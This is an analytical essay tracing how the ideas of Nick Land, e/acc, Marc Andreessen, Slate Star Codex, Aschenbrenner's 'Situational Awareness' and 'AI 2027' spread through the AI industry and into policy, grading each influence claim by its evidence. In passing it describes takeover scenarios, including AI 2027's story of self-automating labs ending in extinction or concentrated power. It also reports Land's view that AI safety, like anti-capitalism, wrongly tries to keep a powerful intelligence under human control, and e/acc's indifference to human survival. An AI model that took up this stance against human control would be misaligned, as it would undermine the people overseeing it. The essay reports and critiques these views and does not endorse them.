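E/acc started on Twitter in May 2022. The account Beff Jezos, whose name is a pun on Jeff Bezos, introduced it as "a direct product [of the] tech Twitter schizosphere", according to The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*. Its founders described its beginnings in a live Twitter audio chat the following March, transcribed in diyhpl.us' *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca* (2023). Beff said that effective altruism was popular and "we decided to troll them a bit", and he credited the name to a user called Zesty. Bayeslord,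 the other main account, remembered the two of them talking at three or four in the morning to between five and twenty people.

The name is therefore better evidence of a link to effective altruism than of one to Land. "Schizosphere" is also weak evidence of Land's influence, because "schizo" was common slang on Twitter by then, though the word might be a nod to Gilles Deleuze and Félix Guattari, Land's early inspiration, who called their own method schizoanalysis. A person could have picked up even "accelerationism" without reading Land, since the word had been in fairly wide use since about 2017, the year of his own summary, *A Quick-and-Dirty Introduction to Accelerationism*. The political scientist Samo Burja responded to the launch by complaining that accelerationism was "now just a buzzword".

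The founders of e/acc knew Land's work, or at least knew of it. In *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, Beff Jezos and bayeslord (July 2022) wrote that they wanted to hasten the "technocapital singularity", a phrase Land had used in his 1994 talk "Meltdown" and one they are unlikely to have come up with independently. They also called capitalism a form of intelligence, and added in a footnote that this "was also something that Nick Land would emphasize" in what they called accelerationism's founding text. The word "also" suggests that Land had the same idea, not that they got it from him. But they plainly regarded him as the founder of accelerationism, and it is *documented* that e/acc took vocabulary from him.

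The Warwick group's word "hyperstition", meaning a fiction that makes itself come true, also turned up later. Manifold's *Beff Jezos and Effective Accelerationism*, an interview with the man behind the Beff Jezos account, has a chapter called "Hyperstition vs AI Doom", though the podcast's makers may have chosen that title. The word suits a movement that thinks gloomy predictions about AI help to produce a gloomy future.

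Forbes identified the man in December 2023 as Guillaume Verdon, a Canadian physicist who had worked on quantum computing at Google. He was then running Extropic, which Fortune (2023) describes as a stealth AI hardware startup. The company's name recalls the Extropians, though it may just be a physicist's joke about entropy. The Extropians' mixture of free markets, self-organisation and expansion into space is at least as close to e/acc as anything in Land's work.

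### The argument from physics

Verdon starts his account of history with heat, rather than with trade and machines as Land does. He relies on the physicist Jeremy England, who proposed a mechanism called dissipative adaptation. Under some conditions, matter that receives a steady supply of outside energy may settle into arrangements that are good at absorbing that energy and releasing it as heat. England hoped this would help explain how lifelike structures form.

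The idea builds on a theorem that Gavin Crooks proved in the late 1990s. Suppose that a system in surroundings at temperature *T* changes from one state to another along some path and releases heat *Q* on the way. Then

probability of taking the path ÷ probability of retracing it = e^(*Q*/*kT*),

where *k* is Boltzmann's constant and each probability is for a system already at the relevant starting point. If a change releases 10*kT* of heat, taking the path is about 22,000 times as likely as retracing it. Changes that release a lot of heat are therefore hard to undo, and a system that keeps absorbing energy may accumulate them, as a ratchet accumulates clicks.

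*Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* extends this to the whole of history. It describes life as matter that has become good at capturing energy and copying itself, and says intelligence helps life find new energy sources faster. In its account, companies and states are "meta-organisms" made of many intelligent beings, and capitalism sends resources to the ones most useful to civilisation. It argues that the universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter captures more energy, so people should follow the "will of the universe" and help civilisation grow.

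The theorem doesn't support that conclusion. It compares a change with the same change in reverse, so it can't rank two different futures, such as one with fast AI development and one with slow. It also doesn't determine how fast anything happens. At room temperature and ordinary pressure, thermodynamics favours diamond turning into graphite, but the change is too slow to notice. Releasing heat also isn't the same as flourishing, since a forest fire releases a lot of heat.

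Even if the universe did favour growth, it wouldn't follow that anyone ought to promote it. A commenter on the text imagined a doctor who won't treat a middle-aged woman's cancer because the universe wills the nutrients in her body to return to the soil. If Verdon replied that he likes growth for its own sake and uses physics only to show that it is possible, his case for speed would depend on whether growth is good for anyone, which is the question he was supposed to settle with physics.

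The founders' second borrowing from science is Fisher's theorem, named after the British geneticist and statistician Ronald Fisher, which they use against regulation. In its simplest form, suppose that group *i* makes up a share *p*ᵢ of a population and grows at the rate *r*ᵢ, and that the average growth rate is *r̄*. A group that grows faster than average gains share, so *p*ᵢ changes at the rate *p*ᵢ(*r*ᵢ − *r̄*). The average growth rate therefore changes at the rate

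Σ *p*ᵢ*r*ᵢ(*r*ᵢ − *r̄*),

which is the variance of the growth rates. The more the groups differ, the faster the average rises. If half an economy consists of firms growing at 1 per cent a year and half of firms growing at 5 per cent, the variance is 0.0004, and average growth rises from 3 per cent to about 3.04 per cent in a year. The founders conclude that governments slow progress when they make everybody do things the same way.

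In this example, though, the average rises only because the slow firms make up a smaller part of the economy, not because any firm has improved. If machines are the fast group and humans the slow one, the same equation describes machines replacing humans.

The founders more or less accept this. They write that e/acc has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate", meaning that they don't care whether minds are biological. Beff calls himself a post-humanist and expects the "light of consciousness/intelligence" to move into non-biological bodies to reach the stars. To the fear that our successors might not be conscious, the founders reply that unconscious intelligences would be at a thermodynamic or evolutionary disadvantage. They give no calculation to support this, and it is far from obvious. If a machine could do the same work without feeling anything, its lack of consciousness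 would not be an evolutionary disadvantage.

E/acc was thus a successionist movement when it started, even if later admirers took it to be something else. The claim that it got this idea from Land is *resemblance only*. The idea could have come from Hans Moravec, who had written about machine descendants much more cheerfully than Land. Given the footnote, it is *probable* that Land contributed to e/acc's view of capitalism as a kind of intelligence. The main rival source is the economist Friedrich Hayek, who thought of the market as a way of using knowledge that no single person has. Land told Lê that, of the Austrian economists, Hayek had the instincts closest to his own.

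### Andreessen's manifesto

The March 2023 audio chat was titled "bayeslord v. pmarca" (pmarca is Andreessen's Twitter handle). One speaker praised people for "contributing to the techno-capital machine" when others wanted to destroy it and give control to "a few hall monitors". On 16 October, Andreessen (2023) wrote in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* that technology and markets together make "what Nick Land has termed the techno-capital machine". 404 Media pointed out that he had put "e/acc" in his Twitter name by then.

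Andreessen credits Land, so it is *documented* that Land's vocabulary reached him. It is *probable* that the vocabulary came through e/acc. Andreessen may also have read Land, but his wording is closer to the chat than to "Meltdown", where Land wrote of a technocapital singularity. The word "machine" also suits Andreessen's purposes better than "singularity", because a machine normally has an owner and does what the owner wants.

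The manifesto ends with a list of 56 patron saints, including Land. Andreessen evidently liked something about him, but the list is too varied to show what, though readers often cite it as proof of Land's importance. It also includes Andy Warhol, Bertrand Russell and John Galt, a character in an Ayn Rand novel, but not Yarvin. Beff Jezos and Bayeslord come first only because the list starts with Twitter accounts. The remaining names, including Land's at 43rd, are in alphabetical order by first name.

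The manifesto's argument owes much more to free-market economics. Andreessen argues that growth can come from more people, more natural resources or better technology, and that only technology has no limit. In his view, markets turn technology into lower prices, which leave people with money to spend on other things, and because human wants are infinite, there will always be more work to do. He cites the economist William Nordhaus's finding that innovators keep only about 2 per cent of the value they create, with the rest going to everybody else. He also argues that AI can prevent deaths from disease, car crashes and much else, so slowing it down means letting people die, which he calls "a form of murder".

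Two steps in Andreessen's argument are doubtful. First, he says high employment is guaranteed at any level of technology by comparative advantage, the principle that even somebody who is best at everything gains by buying most things from others. The principle does imply that people would still have something to sell in a world of superior machines, but not that they would earn enough to live on. Second, he counts the deaths that AI could have prevented but not those it might cause. Somebody who thinks there is even a small chance of AI killing everyone would need to weigh one against the other. Andreessen instead lists "existential risk" first among the names for what he calls a sixty-year "demoralization campaign" against technology.

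Andreessen was an optimist about technology long before e/acc existed. He argued in "Why Software Is Eating the World" (2011) that software companies would take over large parts of the economy, and in "It's Time to Build" (2020) that America was suffering because it was unwilling to build things. The claim that Land or e/acc converted him to techno-optimism is therefore *contradicted*. Land and e/acc gave him new words for what he already believed, and some allies.

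Andreessen has stayed interested in accelerationism. Andreessen and Ellis (2025) discussed e/acc's thermodynamic roots in *AI and Accelerationism with Marc Andreessen*, an episode of the podcast Hermitix. Two months later his firm, Andreessen Horowitz, spent part of another podcast episode explaining who Land was, which suggests that many of its followers still didn't know.

### What happened to human extinction?

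| | Land | *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* | Andreessen |
|---|---|---|---|
| What drives history | A loop of markets and machines that nobody controls | Matter's tendency to capture more energy, which produces life, then intelligence, then capitalism | Human ideas and wants, which technology and markets turn into growth |
| The fate of humans | "Nothing human makes it out of the near-future" | Minds move into non-biological bodies, and it doesn't matter whether they stay human | At least 50 billion people, all richer, some of them on other planets |
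| The role of markets | They are the intelligence that is escaping from human control | They are a form of intelligence that finds energy and puts it to use for civilisation | They are a discovery machine that serves people and makes goods cheap |
| Politics | Mostly a way of containing capitalism. He would like a patchwork of small states run as companies | Against control from above, and interested in competing "network states" | Strong liberal democracies, free markets and a welfare system, but no universal basic income |

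Land's ideas became less menacing in two stages. Like Land, Verdon and Bayeslord were indifferent to whether humans survived, but they were cheerful about it and promised that consciousness would survive. Andreessen then dropped the indifference. He writes that the techno-capital machine "serves us" and may be "the most pro-human thing there is".

Land told Sobchak, in *In conversation with Nick Land, the ‘father of accelerationism’*, that acceleration "isn't progress", and called it "a kind of entropy with speed attached". Asked whether he was an optimist or a pessimist, he said neither category applied. He thinks people can't command the process, only cooperate with it. The claim that Andreessen took his doctrine from Land is *contradicted* on what the techno-capital machine is for, because Andreessen asserts the opposite of Land's view in his manifesto.

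Land and Andreessen agree about their opponents. Land told Lê that AI safety and anti-capitalism are "at least strongly analogous", since both try to keep a powerful intelligence under human control. Andreessen also groups AI risk with central planning and Communism in his list of enemies. But Andreessen wants to defeat these opponents so that people can have what they want, while Land expects their defeat to make what people want irrelevant.

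Xenogothic, who writes on accelerationist theory, dismisses e/acc in the 2023 post *Effective Accelerationism* as "nothing more than a rebranding of neoliberalist market optimism". Someone who has spent years on a theory has reason to resent strangers using its name, but the description fits the manifesto well. It fits the founders' text less well, because the founders look forward to leaving the human body behind, and few neoliberal economists have shared that hope.

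Land's own test for an accelerationist is much easier to pass. He told Lê about a group of communists who want to speed up capitalism because they expect it to abolish work. He thinks they are wrong about where it leads, but if they recommend acceleration, he said, "then I'm your brother". Andreessen easily passes this test. So does anyone who builds data centres as fast as possible, even if they have never heard of Land, so the test can't show whom he has influenced.

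### Who meant it?

Garry Tan, the head of Y Combinator, was among the technology figures who publicly adopted the label, putting "e/acc" in his Twitter profile. Joe Lonsdale, an investor and co-founder of the data company Palantir, interviewed Verdon and, in a post introducing the episode, called e/acc "the antidote" to dystopian stories about technology. Both men seem sincere, but they are endorsing the slogan that technology is good and should go faster, which a successful technology investor is likely to believe already. Their endorsement of e/acc is *documented*, while any debt to Land is *resemblance only*.

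In 2023, Sam Altman responded to e/acc on Twitter, "you cannot out-accelerate me". This was close to true, since he ran the company that had released ChatGPT, while Verdon's supporters were mostly posting memes. But in May of that year he had also asked the United States Senate to create an agency to license the most powerful AI systems, which e/acc opposes. The remark shows that he knew of the movement and wanted to tease it. As evidence that e/acc influenced him, it rates *resemblance only*.

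There is very little evidence for the claim that nearly everybody at OpenAI shared the e/acc outlook. No survey of the staff supports it. In November 2023 Thiel told Altman almost the opposite, that Yudkowsky had programmed half of OpenAI's staff, though both claims may be wrong.

The claim also depends on what "outlook" means. If it means wanting to build powerful AI soon, then nearly everybody at OpenAI probably did share it, including many effective altruists, but that would be because people who wanted to build it applied to work there. If it means opposing safety rules, or not caring whether minds stay human, nobody has produced the evidence the claim needs. The claim that e/acc spread through OpenAI's staff is therefore *resemblance only*.

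### A party in San Francisco

In early 2026 a roomful of people gathered in San Francisco to welcome Land in person. The invitation called the event a "Nick Land Acknowledgement", a joke about the statements that some American institutions make about Indigenous land. VICE's *Sunset on the Dark Enlightenment* describes the evening, which was organised by Wolf Tivy, the founder of *Palladium* magazine. The reporter heard that the mansion where it was held belonged to David Holz, the head of the AI image company Midjourney. *The New Yorker* named Holz as the host and reported that Richard Craib, who founded the hedge fund Numerai, had paid for Land's travel, and that staff of AI companies were among the guests.

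The guests included the musician Grimes and Max Novendstern, who co-founded the cryptocurrency project Worldcoin with Altman. Land answered questions for about an hour on Calvinism, simulation and the inevitability of human death. Yarvin then joined him and did most of the talking. According to VICE, the two had never met before. Their joint appearance wasn't on the programme, and a guest said afterwards that he had suggested it to Tivy.

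A few months before the party, an occult researcher told Tucker Carlson's audience that Land was "huge in Silicon Valley", The New World reports. The party seems to support this. It is good evidence that wealthy people wanted to meet Land and that at least two founders of technology companies helped them do so. If The New Yorker's account is right, it is *documented* that Holz and Craib welcomed Land in San Francisco. That would show founders helping Land, but not that his ideas reached founders, which is the claim people usually make.

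Attendance proves much less about belief. The VICE reporter got in through a friend who had a link, and found the ideas disturbing. While waiting for Land to speak, another guest he knew said philosophy was boring. Grimes had to be pushed across the room to say hello. Some of the AI company staff may have been disciples, and others may have come for a party with a notorious philosopher. To tell them apart, you would need to know what each person thought before the party and did afterward.

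The party took place more than three years after e/acc began and more than two years after Andreessen's manifesto, so it can't have caused either. At most it shows that Land had become famous among technologists by 2026, and the manifesto was probably one reason for his fame.

### Did any of it reach the government?

VICE also writes that Land's ideas "have started influencing the policies of the most powerful people on Earth", but gives no example. The most likely candidate is American AI policy. In February 2025 Vice-President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that governments should regulate AI lightly. According to Ecstatic Integration, e/acc supporters celebrated the speech, as they had Donald Trump's election, and an observer called the speech "jingoistic accelerationism".

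People often celebrate things they didn't cause. Vance had ordinary reasons to oppose regulation, including competition with China and the wishes of technology companies. He does have a link to neoreaction, because he once worked for Thiel and cited Yarvin approvingly on a podcast in 2021, but his remark there was about replacing civil servants, not about AI.

Andreessen is a more plausible route. Sobchak calls him an official adviser to the White House, and he had been arguing against restrictions on AI for some time. He probably helped shape the administration's attitude. But he brought his own long-standing view that technology does more good when governments leave it alone, which he would have held without Land's writing.

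The claim that Land's ideas shaped AI policy is *resemblance only*, and some of his ideas don't even resemble the policy much. An American government that wants to beat China needs a strong nation state. But VICE reports that Land told the guests in San Francisco he would love to see the world break up into tiny states, though he didn't expect it soon.

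## What did blogs, podcasts and private chats add?

Many people at AI companies have never met Yudkowsky, Bostrom or Land. Any influence these writers had on them came through something they read or heard, or through an acquaintance who had. Communication researchers call the second route the two-step flow. Paul Lazarsfeld and his colleagues at Columbia University proposed it after a study of the 1940 presidential election in which voters in an Ohio county mentioned conversations more often than newspapers or radio. Lazarsfeld and Elihu Katz developed the idea in *Personal Influence* (1955). Katz's review of the evidence, *The Two-Step Flow of Communication* (1957), suggests that people he called opinion leaders often pick up ideas from the media and pass them on to others who follow the news less closely. An opinion leader can be an ordinary person, such as a neighbour who follows the news.

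News online often spreads in more than two steps. Serafino, Clemente and colleagues (2024), in *Analysis of flows in social media uncovers a new multi-step model*, reconstructed the most likely paths by which links to 69 news outlets spread on Twitter around the 2020 American election. About 5 per cent of the accounts on those paths got the news directly from an outlet, 55 per cent got it through one intermediary, and 39 per cent through two. Ordinary users supplied nearly a third of the links in the second step. But people can retweet a link without believing it or even opening it.

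Ideas about AI often spread through small outlets, and the opinion leaders included columnists, investors, podcast hosts and the heads of rival laboratories. They left several kinds of records.

| Record | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A guest or membership list | Contact | Whether anybody listened |
| Downloads or page views | Reach | Who the readers were, and whether they agreed |
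| A private message citing the source | That the sender used the idea | Whether the sender already believed it |
| A changed public statement after contact | A hint of persuasion | Whether something else caused the change |
| A deleted chat | That people talked | Nearly everything they said |

### How many people read Slate Star Codex?

Scott Alexander ran the blog Slate Star Codex from 2013 until June 2020, when he deleted it because a New York Times reporter, Cade Metz, planned to print his surname. Lewis-Kraus (2020) reports that within days more than 6,000 people had signed a petition supporting him, including Sam Altman, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the cryptocurrency developer Vitalik Buterin. *Silicon Valley’s Safe Space* (Metz, 2021) describes the blog as a window into the minds of many technology leaders. In passages that Noahpinion quotes, Altman calls it essential reading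 among "the people inventing the future". Metz also names Patrick Collison of Stripe as a reader and reports that Andreessen and his partner Ben Horowitz followed the blog on Twitter.

Altman's remark is the best of this evidence, because people can follow a blog on Twitter without reading it, and some may have signed the petition because they objected to a newspaper exposing a pseudonymous writer.

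Noahpinion, an economics blog, disputes that Slate Star Codex was essential to the industry. About 8,000 readers answered Alexander's 2020 survey, while the San Francisco Bay Area had about 387,000 technology workers. Even if Slate Star Codex had four times as many readers as respondents, and all of them were Bay Area technology workers, they would have made up 8.3 per cent of that workforce. Only about 40 per cent of respondents worked in computing, which lowers the figure to about 3 per cent. The Scholar's Stage's *The Framers and the Framed* also argues that rationalists had far less influence in Silicon Valley than Metz implied.

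These numbers are good evidence against the idea that the typical programmer got ideas from the blog. They matter less if a few well-placed readers passed its ideas on. Slow Boring names some likely candidates in the press. Ross Douthat and Ezra Klein read the blog, David Brooks quoted Alexander in the New York Times, and the economist Tyler Cowen praised it.

The clearest case of an idea passing through Slate Star Codex is "Should AI Be Open?", Alexander's December 2015 criticism of OpenAI's plan to share its research. The post opens with a parable in which people fear that one country will monopolise the atomic bomb. They send every household instructions for building one from Model T parts, and within a week both hemispheres are destroyed.

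Sixteen days later Demis Hassabis sent Musk the link that Musk forwarded to his colleagues. OpenAI (2024) published part of the resulting exchange without naming Hassabis, but the trial record, reproduced in Internal Tech Emails' *Steve Jobs and hiring* (2026), shows that he was the sender. He told Musk that OpenAI's approach might be "actually very dangerous" and recommended the post for "the more obvious points". He also asked for counter-arguments, and Ilya Sutskever gave Musk an answer that conceded much of the case.

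It is therefore *documented* that Alexander's argument reached the heads of both laboratories. Hassabis wrote that there were considerations beyond those in the post, so he probably had his own doubts about openness and found Alexander's wording useful. He also had a reason to raise them, since openness was helping OpenAI compete with him for researchers.

### The same guests on two podcasts

Lex Fridman, a computer scientist, and Dwarkesh Patel, who started his podcast as a student, publish interviews that can last several hours. Between March and December 2023, Fridman interviewed Altman, Yudkowsky, Andreessen and Guillaume Verdon, the physicist behind Beff Jezos. Patel's guests that year included Andreessen, Sutskever, Yudkowsky, Shane Legg and Dario Amodei. Listeners to either podcast could hear from the head of an AI company, from Yudkowsky, who thought such companies might kill everyone,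 and from Andreessen, who thought people like Yudkowsky were holding back progress.

Podcast guests didn't necessarily listen to one another, but hosts sometimes put one guest's argument to another. In March 2023 Fridman asked Altman about Yudkowsky's warning that AI would probably kill everybody. Altman replied that there was some chance of it and that people should acknowledge this. He had already called superhuman AI a threat to humanity's existence in 2015, so the interview is no evidence that Yudkowsky or Fridman changed Altman's mind. Podcasts are more useful as dated, word-for-word records of what people were willing to say in public than as evidence of influence. They can also bring an unknown writer to a large audience very quickly.

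### Two essays for people in power

Leopold Aschenbrenner launched his essay "Situational Awareness" in June 2024 with a four-hour interview on Patel's podcast. He had co-founded Columbia University's effective altruism group and worked for Sam Bankman-Fried's charity, then joined OpenAI's team on controlling superintelligence. OpenAI had fired him two months before the interview, accusing him of leaking information. He said he had only asked outside researchers for comments on a safety document, and that OpenAI had really fired him for complaining about poor security.

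The essay's forecast is mostly extrapolation. Aschenbrenner estimated that the computing power used to train the best models was growing about threefold a year, and that better algorithms were making each unit of it about three times as effective each year. Together these give roughly a tenfold gain every year, or 10,000-fold in four years. He thought a gain of about this size separated GPT-2 from GPT-4, and that another could plausibly produce AGI by 2027. He urged the American government to protect the laboratories from spies and take charge of the work before China caught up.

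An AI governance expert told Fortune (2025) that Aschenbrenner's ideas were already common wisdom inside the laboratories, and that he had packaged them well. If so, he was an opinion leader in Katz's sense, and the ideas travelled from the AI companies to investors and officials. Many claims about influence in Silicon Valley assume that ideas travel the other way.

Some of those investors backed the hedge fund he started, also called Situational Awareness. Its backers included Patrick Collison and his brother John, Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross. But Patrick Collison had met him at a dinner in 2021, and Fortune reports that Friedman got to know him after reading one of his blog posts in 2023, so the essay didn't introduce him to either man. The essay *probably* did help to persuade Graham Duncan, a veteran hedge fund investor who called it "provocative", put his own money into the fund and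 became its adviser.

The fund's later size is a poor measure of how many people Aschenbrenner convinced, because it grew largely through borrowing and rising share prices. *How Leopold Aschenbrenner built a $45 billion AI hedge fund* (Son, 2026) reports that the fund held $45 billion at its peak in July 2026 and about $10 billion by the end of that month. After chip stocks fell, its lenders demanded more collateral, and it had to sell its leveraged holdings to the investment firm Citadel at a discount. *Leopold Aschenbrenner's AI fund lost most of its value* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that it made a new $400 million bet within days. The collapse shows that borrowing heavily to buy volatile shares is dangerous, whether or not AGI is near.

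Officials acted on Aschenbrenner's essay less than investors did. Dubach, in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, checked the essay against events up to May 2026 and found that most of the technical forecasts he examined had come true or were on course. But the laboratories had not merged, Congress had not provided trillions of dollars, and the government had loosened export controls. Ivanka Trump had praised the essay on social media, which shows that it reached the president's family but is weak evidence that it influenced policy.

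"AI 2027" appeared in April 2025. Daniel Kokotajlo, another former OpenAI researcher, wrote it with four co-authors, including Scott Alexander. It tells a month-by-month story in which AI companies automate their own research, and it ends in either human extinction or an irreversible concentration of power. Rodriguez says that more than a million people read it in its first few weeks. Page counts don't show how many of them finished it, but one reader has said that he read it.

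Kokotajlo appeared on Ross Douthat's podcast on 15 May (Douthat, 2025, *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse*). Within a week Douthat had also interviewed Vice-President JD Vance, who said he was worried about AI and had read Kokotajlo's paper. When Douthat asked about a pause in AI development, Vance wondered whether China would pause too.

It is *documented* that "AI 2027" reached Vance and *probable* that it added to his worry, since he brought it up while explaining that worry. But his answer about China gave little sign that he would act on the worry. Three months earlier he had told the Paris summit that governments should regulate AI lightly, a view compatible with being worried. Nobody has traced any of his decisions to the essay. Mowshowitz, in *AI #117*, was impressed by how seriously Vance had thought about the subject and took the episode as a reason for other people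 to write essays.

It is uncertain whether Vance found the essay through Douthat. If he did, it reached him roughly as Katz's model describes, since Alexander helped write it and Douthat, a longtime reader of Alexander's blog, would have brought it to Vance's attention.

In 2026 Kokotajlo's group published a sequel, "AI 2040: Plan A". Rodriguez and Cox summarise it as a story in which the United States and China agree to a verified ban on runaway improvement in AI, and superintelligence arrives only after a decade of safety work.

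### Chats that delete themselves

Vance made his remark to a journalist, so it is on the record. Historians can recover much less of what investors and founders say about politics and technology in private group chats. For *The group chats that changed America*, Smith (2025) interviewed about 20 participants in a network of chats around Marc Andreessen. In spring 2020, Sriram Krishnan started a WhatsApp group called Build with a dozen prominent people from Silicon Valley. Within a year he had started dozens more, on subjects that included AI. He later worked for Andreessen's firm and then advised the White House on AI. Erik Torenberg, an entrepreneur, ran another set of groups, with the more political ones on the encrypted service Signal.

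Andreessen told Fridman in February 2025 that the chats were "the equivalent of samizdat", the banned literature that Soviet dissidents copied by hand. He credited the chats' success to encryption and disappearing messages, which members could set to vanish within minutes or even 30 seconds.

The writer Thomas Chatterton Williams, who was in one of the groups for a time, said an outsider would "think everyone was arriving at conclusions independently". Robert Merton found that independent discovery is common, but hidden contact between people can look the same from the outside.

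At least one chat began with people who already agreed. In May 2022 Andreessen asked the conservative writer Richard Hanania to "make me a chat of smart right-wing people", which suggests that he wanted their company before the chat could have persuaded him. Hanania says that Andreessen "radicalized over time", while a friend of Andreessen's says it was Hanania who changed. The messages that could have settled this no longer exist. The activist Christopher Rufo, a member of an earlier group, said he saw the chats as a way to "radicalize tech elites", which is good evidence of his intent but does little to show that he succeeded.

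Smith also says that the chats helped bring Curtis Yarvin into the mainstream, but he cites no message or witness. Andreessen's firm invested in Yarvin's company years before the chats began, so the chats can't have introduced Andreessen to him. The claim that they spread Yarvin's ideas remains *resemblance only*.

Signal kept the names Andreessen gave Hanania's group, one of which was "Last Men, apparently". The Last Man is Nietzsche's figure of a comfortable person who no longer strives for anything, and Andreessen's manifesto of October 2023 lists him among its enemies. Hanania left the group in June 2023, so if the name dates from his time there, the theme appeared in the chat before it appeared in the manifesto. But Andreessen liked choosing the names himself, so he may have brought the idea to the chat rather than picked it up there. A firmer example of a chat reaching the public is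 a podcast debate between the investor Mark Cuban and the politician Vivek Ramaswamy, which began as an argument in one of the groups. The debate had no known connection with any doctrine about AI.

emptywheel (2025) objects that political chats of this kind were nothing new, and points to a group that began in 2015 and became public through a criminal case. Musk's lawsuit similarly exposed the emails that founded OpenAI. Private conversations tend to enter history because somebody leaks them or a court demands them, and neither is a fair way to choose a sample.

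Private chats leave less evidence than blogs, which biases the history towards public channels. Suppose 100 founders picked up an idea, 60 in private chats and 40 from a blog. If historians can find evidence for 10 per cent of the first group and 90 per cent of the second, they will identify 6 founders from the chats and 36 from the blog. The blog will seem to account for 86 per cent of cases when it accounts for 40 per cent. Finding more blog posts won't correct the error. A historian would need to know how often chat messages survive, which almost nobody knows.

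### Land on air

Two broadcasts about Nick Land in October 2025 show how awkward this gap can be. *Monitoring the Situation #3*, an Andreessen Horowitz podcast (Dell, Boyle and colleagues, 2025), introduced him as "Silicon Valley’s favorite Dark Enlightenment philosopher". Erik Torenberg and Katherine Boyle, both partners at the firm, discussed him with Eddy Lazzarin, chief technology officer of its cryptocurrency arm. Tucker Carlson also devoted much of an episode to Land, with the occult researcher Conrad Flynn as his guest.

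Torenberg and Boyle were early members of Hanania's chat, and Hanania later added Carlson. Land may have come up in the chat, one broadcast may have prompted the other, or both may have followed the news. Spike Art Magazine's *Nick Land November* lists articles about Land that autumn in the Financial Times, Compact and Tablet, and calls the overlap "seemingly unplanned". The claim that the chat led to the broadcasts is *resemblance only*.

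Carlson's programme reached many people, but they heard Land described as a danger. According to The New World's *Nick Land, the dark magus of AI*, Flynn told Carlson that Land thinks people are using AI to build the demons of the Book of Revelation. Spike Art Magazine describes Carlson holding up a printout of the Numogram, an occult diagram from Land's old Warwick group. A viewer could have learned Land's name from the programme and wanted to ban AI as a result.

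Land denied that a strange idea of his had passed into Silicon Valley. He told Compact that the movement was "completely the other way", and that "stuff is coming back to us". People seldom deny their own importance, so his denial deserves some weight. But it also fits his philosophy, since he has always held that technology and capital drive events and that philosophers only notice them. Andreessen credited Land with the term "techno-capital machine", so at least some vocabulary did travel from Land to an investor.

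### Can a fiction make itself true?

The Warwick group's hyperstition is also a theory of how ideas spread. A fiction changes the world until it no longer looks like fiction, and people then believe it because it fits what they see, whereas in the two-step flow an idea spreads because people pass it on. A favourite example was William Gibson's "cyberspace", which appeared in science fiction before engineers who had read him set out to build something like it.

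Part of this resembles the self-fulfilling prophecy that Merton described in 1948, using the example of a sound bank that fails because its customers believe it will. The group chats may have helped to produce something similar in 2023, when worry about Silicon Valley Bank turned into a run on it. Smith notes that the chats briefly came to public attention at the time. The bank had real losses, but each withdrawal gave the remaining customers a better reason to leave.

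A former effective altruist strategist told Fortune that Aschenbrenner's talk of a race to AGI "becomes a self-fulfilling prophecy". Such claims can be tested, because a self-fulfilling belief has to come before the outcome, lead people to act on it, and make the outcome more likely. Aschenbrenner can't have started the race, since the United States had restricted exports of advanced chips to China in October 2022, almost two years before his essay. He may have intensified it, but that is much harder to measure.

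Dubach's results don't fit the theory well. If the essay had made itself true, the proposals that depended on readers believing it, such as a merger of the laboratories, should have done best. Those mostly failed, while the forecasts that only required companies to go on as they were mostly held up. This is only one essay, though, and its fund did put money behind its predictions. A better test would be to collect many forecasts that seemed equally plausible when they appeared, and check whether the widely read ones came true more often than the obscure ones. It would also have to allow for warnings. Kokotajlo's group wrote about extinction in the hope of preventing it, so if their story works as they intended, the extinction it describes will not happen.

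Land's version goes further than Merton's. In a 1993 essay he described the history of capitalism as an invasion from the future by an artificial intelligence that assembles itself out of the past. No evidence could distinguish this from the ordinary view that people read stories about intelligent machines and then tried to build them. We would expect the stories to come before the machines on either view, so the order of events favors neither.

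Language models have given hyperstition a more literal form, because they learn from text that includes decades of stories about AI. In *Existential Conversations with Large Language Models*, Shanahan and Singler (2024) analysed two long conversations that Shanahan had with Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus in March 2024, one of them 43,000 words long. The conversations covered consciousness, Buddhism, the end of the world and hyperstition itself, and the researchers traced the model's imagery to religious texts, science fiction, niche intellectual movements and online communities. Shanahan had used elaborate prompts to steer the model towards such themes, so the conversations show that it could reproduce them, but not whether they affect its behaviour elsewhere. Researchers can test that in models, though not in founders, by training otherwise identical models with and without stories about hostile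 AI.

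## Do these ideas form one tradition?

Yudkowsky expects companies like OpenAI to kill everyone, and Andreessen calls slowing AI down a form of murder. Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who studies the harms of AI, and the philosopher Émile Torres place both men in the same tradition. In a 2024 paper, "The TESCREAL Bundle", they argue that seven overlapping movements drive the race to build AGI, and that all seven descend from eugenics. TESCREAL is an acronym of the movements' names. The dates below come from Globaia, a website that summarises the paper for general readers.

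| Movement | Central idea | Start |
|---|---|---|
| Transhumanism | People should use technology to become more than human | 1957 (the word), late 1980s (the movement) |
| Extropianism | Intelligence and order should expand without limit | 1988 |
| Singularitarianism | Self-improving AI will soon transform the world | 1991 |
| Cosmism | Our posthuman descendants should spread through the universe and remake it | 2010 |
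| Rationalism | People can learn to reason better, and AI is among the most important things to reason about | 2009 |
| Effective altruism | People should do the most good they can with limited resources | 2011 |
| Longtermism | Improving the far future is a key moral priority | Late 2010s |

Torres coined the acronym and set out the case for it in June 2023, in Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*. Jaiswal (2025) summarises the paper in *The TESCREAL Bundle* and says it draws on leading figures' writings, reporting on who funds whom, and histories of eugenics and transhumanism. Scholars still use the term. *Whose Safety?* (2026) builds on it to argue that the movements' promise to liberate humanity leaves out Black and other marginalised people.

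The thesis combines claims about ancestry, membership and ethics, and any of these could be true without the others.

### Does it go back to eugenics?

Eugenics began with the Victorian scientist Francis Galton. Its followers wanted people they considered fit to have more children and everyone else to have fewer. Gebru and Torres call this the first wave, and they date a second wave to the 1990s, when genetic engineering raised the prospect of improving people within a single generation. The biologist Julian Huxley connects the two waves. He popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957 and was president of the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962.

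Transhumanists acknowledge Huxley as an ancestor, and Bostrom quotes him in his 2005 history of the movement. The movement probably owes its name to Huxley, directly or through other writers. But people often choose their intellectual ancestors after forming their views, so the quotation doesn't show that Bostrom got his ideas from Huxley.

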